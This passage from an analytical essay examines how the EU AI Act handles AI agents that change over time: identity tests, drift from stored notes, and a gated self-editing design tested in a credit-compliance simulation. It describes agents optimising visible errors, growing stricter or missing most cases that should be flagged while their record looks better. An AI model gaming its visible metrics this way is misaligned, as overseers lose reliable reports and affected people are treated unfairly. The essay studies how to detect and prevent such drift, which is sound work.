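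Companies often plan to supervise an agent less as it proves reliable. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company described in IMDA's framework, has employees check outsiders' messages before they reach its public agent, and expects to drop this control as the agent improves. That may be reasonable, but the company should measure the improvement before dropping the control.

### Whether it is still the same agent

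Philosophers have long asked whether the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced one by one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that the AI Act already relies on an answer to a similar question about AI systems: the initial assessment describes the system, monitoring checks that it still fits that description, and a substantial modification makes it a new system in law.

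Ferrario's own test depends on what a system does and how well it does it, not on its parts. A system at one time is the same as the system at a later time if it keeps:

- the same function, such as ranking job applicants;
- the same "trustworthiness profile", meaning the requirements it has to meet, such as accuracy and fairness;
- the same "trustworthiness level", a combined measure of how well it meets them.

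Under this test, the vendor could replace the model, the prompt and every tool and still have the same hiring agent, as long as it did the same job to the same standard. If a year of notes made the agent less fair, it could be a different agent even though no component had been replaced. This is a sensible basis for regulation because applicants care about how the agent treats them, not its components.

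The test's weak point is its combined measure, because a gain on one requirement can offset a loss on another. Suppose the vendor scores accuracy and fairness out of 100 and averages them. If both start at 90, and accuracy then rises to 94 while fairness falls to 86, the average is still 90. The agent would still count as the same agent under the test, even though it now treats applicants less fairly. Separate minimum scores for each requirement would avoid this.

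Small changes can also add up unnoticed. No agent scores exactly the same every month, so any practical test for change needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is two points and the fairness score falls by one point a month, the agent passes every month-to-month comparison but loses 12 points in a year. The vendor should therefore compare each version with the one it originally assessed as well as with the previous one.

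Ferrario also asks when two copies of a system count as the same at one moment, and argues that the Act gives no clear test for this for stand-alone high-risk systems. Suppose twelve employers buy the same version of the hiring agent. A year later, the version number hasn't changed, but each copy has its own memory. If an authority found bias in one employer's copy, it could not assume that the other eleven were biased or unbiased. It would have to test each copy with that employer's memory loaded.

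### Drawing a boundary around the running agent

A substantial modification to an agent may be hard to measure because it isn't obvious exactly what belongs to the running agent. Its state at any moment might include its notes, the documents it can look up, its unfinished tasks and the model version in use. Quessadda-Vial's distinction between an agent's configuration and a single run of it helps, because a vendor can give a configuration a version number and compare it with an earlier one. Her method also tracks which components depend on each other, so that a change to one can prompt a review of the rest. But the version number doesn't cover the notes that each run produces, which can make two copies of an agent behave differently.

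The claim is too strong, though. Nobody needs to examine the agent's state to see that an employer has started using it for promotions or has switched off approvals. The vendor could also detect a change in behaviour without knowing its cause, by running the same 500 applications in January and December and comparing the scores.

The vendor needs a boundary once it wants to explain the difference. Suppose that in January the agent scored applicants with career gaps one point lower than similar applicants without them, and in December six points lower. The vendor loads January's notes into December's agent, keeps everything else the same, and the difference falls to two points. The notes probably account for four of the five extra points. This test is possible only if the vendor saved January's notes separately from the rest of the agent. The effect of the notes may not always be this easy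 to separate, since a new model may react differently to old notes.

Testing also requires a boundary around what counts as the agent. If the vendor tested a fresh copy with an empty memory, it would get January's good result again and miss the problem. The vendor could declare what it will save at each assessment, such as the model version, prompt, tools, permissions, notes and stored documents. It can't save the whole internet, so an agent that searches the web will always have some state outside the boundary. The boundary need not be perfect, but that uncertainty is a reason to test more often.

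### Measuring drift

Comparisons between model versions, like peralice's, measure sudden change, not drift. To detect drift, the employer has to measure the same agent repeatedly, and results from real applicants accumulate slowly. Suppose the employer receives 250 applications a month, 50 of them from people with career gaps, and the agent shortlists about half of each group. If the employer used one month of applications to estimate the difference between the groups' shortlisting rates, the estimate would typically be off by about eight percentage points. With a year of applications, the typical error would fall to about two points, but by then the agent might have treated hundreds of people unfairly.

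Running a fixed set of test applications every month would be faster, because the vendor could not mistake a change in the applicants for a change in the agent. The tests should run on a copy of the agent, so that the test applications don't end up in the original's memory. The vendor would still need real results, since a fixed set won't show how the agent handles new kinds of CV.

Feedback can also cause drift. X0PA lets recruiters override its agents' recommendations, and their feedback can help refine the system. But recruiters mostly see the candidates an agent recommends, so they notice a weak candidate on the shortlist but may never learn about a strong one the agent ranked too low. An agent that adjusted itself to reduce visible mistakes could become steadily stricter while its record appeared to improve.

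### Freezing the model

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, studied a similar problem in a simulation of credit decisions. He proposes keeping the model's weights fixed and letting the agent change only its configuration: its instructions, the logic of its tool calls, and how it combines separate units of behaviour. An edit to the configuration can have a stated cause, a test result and a simple way to undo it, whereas a reviewer can't break a weight update down into named changes.

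The system proposes its own edits, but each one must pass a gate before it takes effect. The gate tries the edit on past cases. Among the $n$ cases in which a particular kind of error is possible, it counts the errors that the edit fixes ($b$) and the new ones it causes ($c$). The improvement is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

The gate accepts the edit only if the lower end of this improvement's 95% confidence interval is above zero. The edit must also cause errors in no more than 0.5% of the cases that the system previously got right.

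Suppose an edit fixes 60 false alarms among 1,000 cases and causes 10 new ones. The net improvement is 5%, with a lower limit of about 3.4%. If the system had previously got 3,000 cases right, the 10 new errors are 0.33% of them, so the edit passes. If it caused 20 new errors, they would be 0.67%, and the edit would fail even though it fixed three times as many errors as it caused.

In the experiment, a simulated compliance agent flagged or cleared 23,000 alerts about business customers and their owners. Partway through, the rules changed so that fewer cases needed a flag. In some runs, for example, the minimum ownership stake that mattered rose from 25% to 40%. Analysts reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so missed cases were harder to spot than false alarms.

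Over 90 runs, the gate considered 7,449 edits and accepted 144, none of which increased the error rate on a separate set of past cases. Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check, which accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors. With this check, the system accepted 309 harmful edits, and in 49 of the 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged. In one group of runs it missed an average of 79.7%, but its false-alarm rate looked as good as that of a perfectly updated system because it was flagging far fewer cases.

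This is good evidence that visible errors alone are a poor guide to whether a change is safe. It is much weaker evidence about real agents, because the experiment used no language model. A fixed rule with some random errors stood in for the agent, a random search proposed the edits, and the options always included the right answer. There were no harmful edits among 144, but the true rate of harmful edits could still be about 2%.

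The gate rejected every edit when the past cases kept their old labels, because it counted correct responses under the new rule as mistakes. People had to write the new rule and relabel the old cases first. In the most severe version of one rule change, the 0.5% limit blocked the correct edit in half the runs. The limit also resets after each accepted edit, so ten edits could in principle break nearly 5% of the cases the system had got right.

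The hiring vendor's biggest obstacle is that it rents its model. Akhtyamov acknowledges that his design does not protect against updates by the model's provider. He recommends fixed model versions, recorded tool responses and regular test prompts for agents that run on hosted models. The vendor could use a model with published weights, or pay the developer to keep an old version available. But a fixed model would keep its faults, and the agent's notes would still change.

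The design might still help vendors under Article 43(4). A vendor could describe in its initial assessment which parts of the configuration may change and which tests every edit must pass. The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, but it is uncertain whether a fixed procedure for choosing changes would count.

### Where to set the threshold

Official guidance could settle some of this. CERRE recommends lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, with worked examples like those for medical device software. It also wants most routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. That concern is fair, but companies that supported or contributed to the project, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, would benefit from a high threshold. CERRE also suggests that regulators consider periodic reassessments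 to deal with small changes that build up.

Better evidence would help regulators decide what belongs on the lists. Researchers could take several hiring agents, make a few hundred changes like those vendors and employers make in practice, and fully assess the agent after each one. If model updates often caused an agent to fail and prompt edits almost never did, regulators could reasonably set the rules by type of change. If the failures instead followed large shifts in the rankings, whatever the cause, a better rule would require a new assessment whenever more than a certain share of rankings changed on a fixed set of applications.

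The researchers should include long sequences of small edits and agents with a year of real memories, and compare every version with the original. They should report how many unnecessary assessments each threshold would cause, since a threshold that caught every failure might require a new assessment every week. Changes in human oversight would still need their own rule, because people can stop checking an agent's rejections even when it ranks applicants exactly as it did before.
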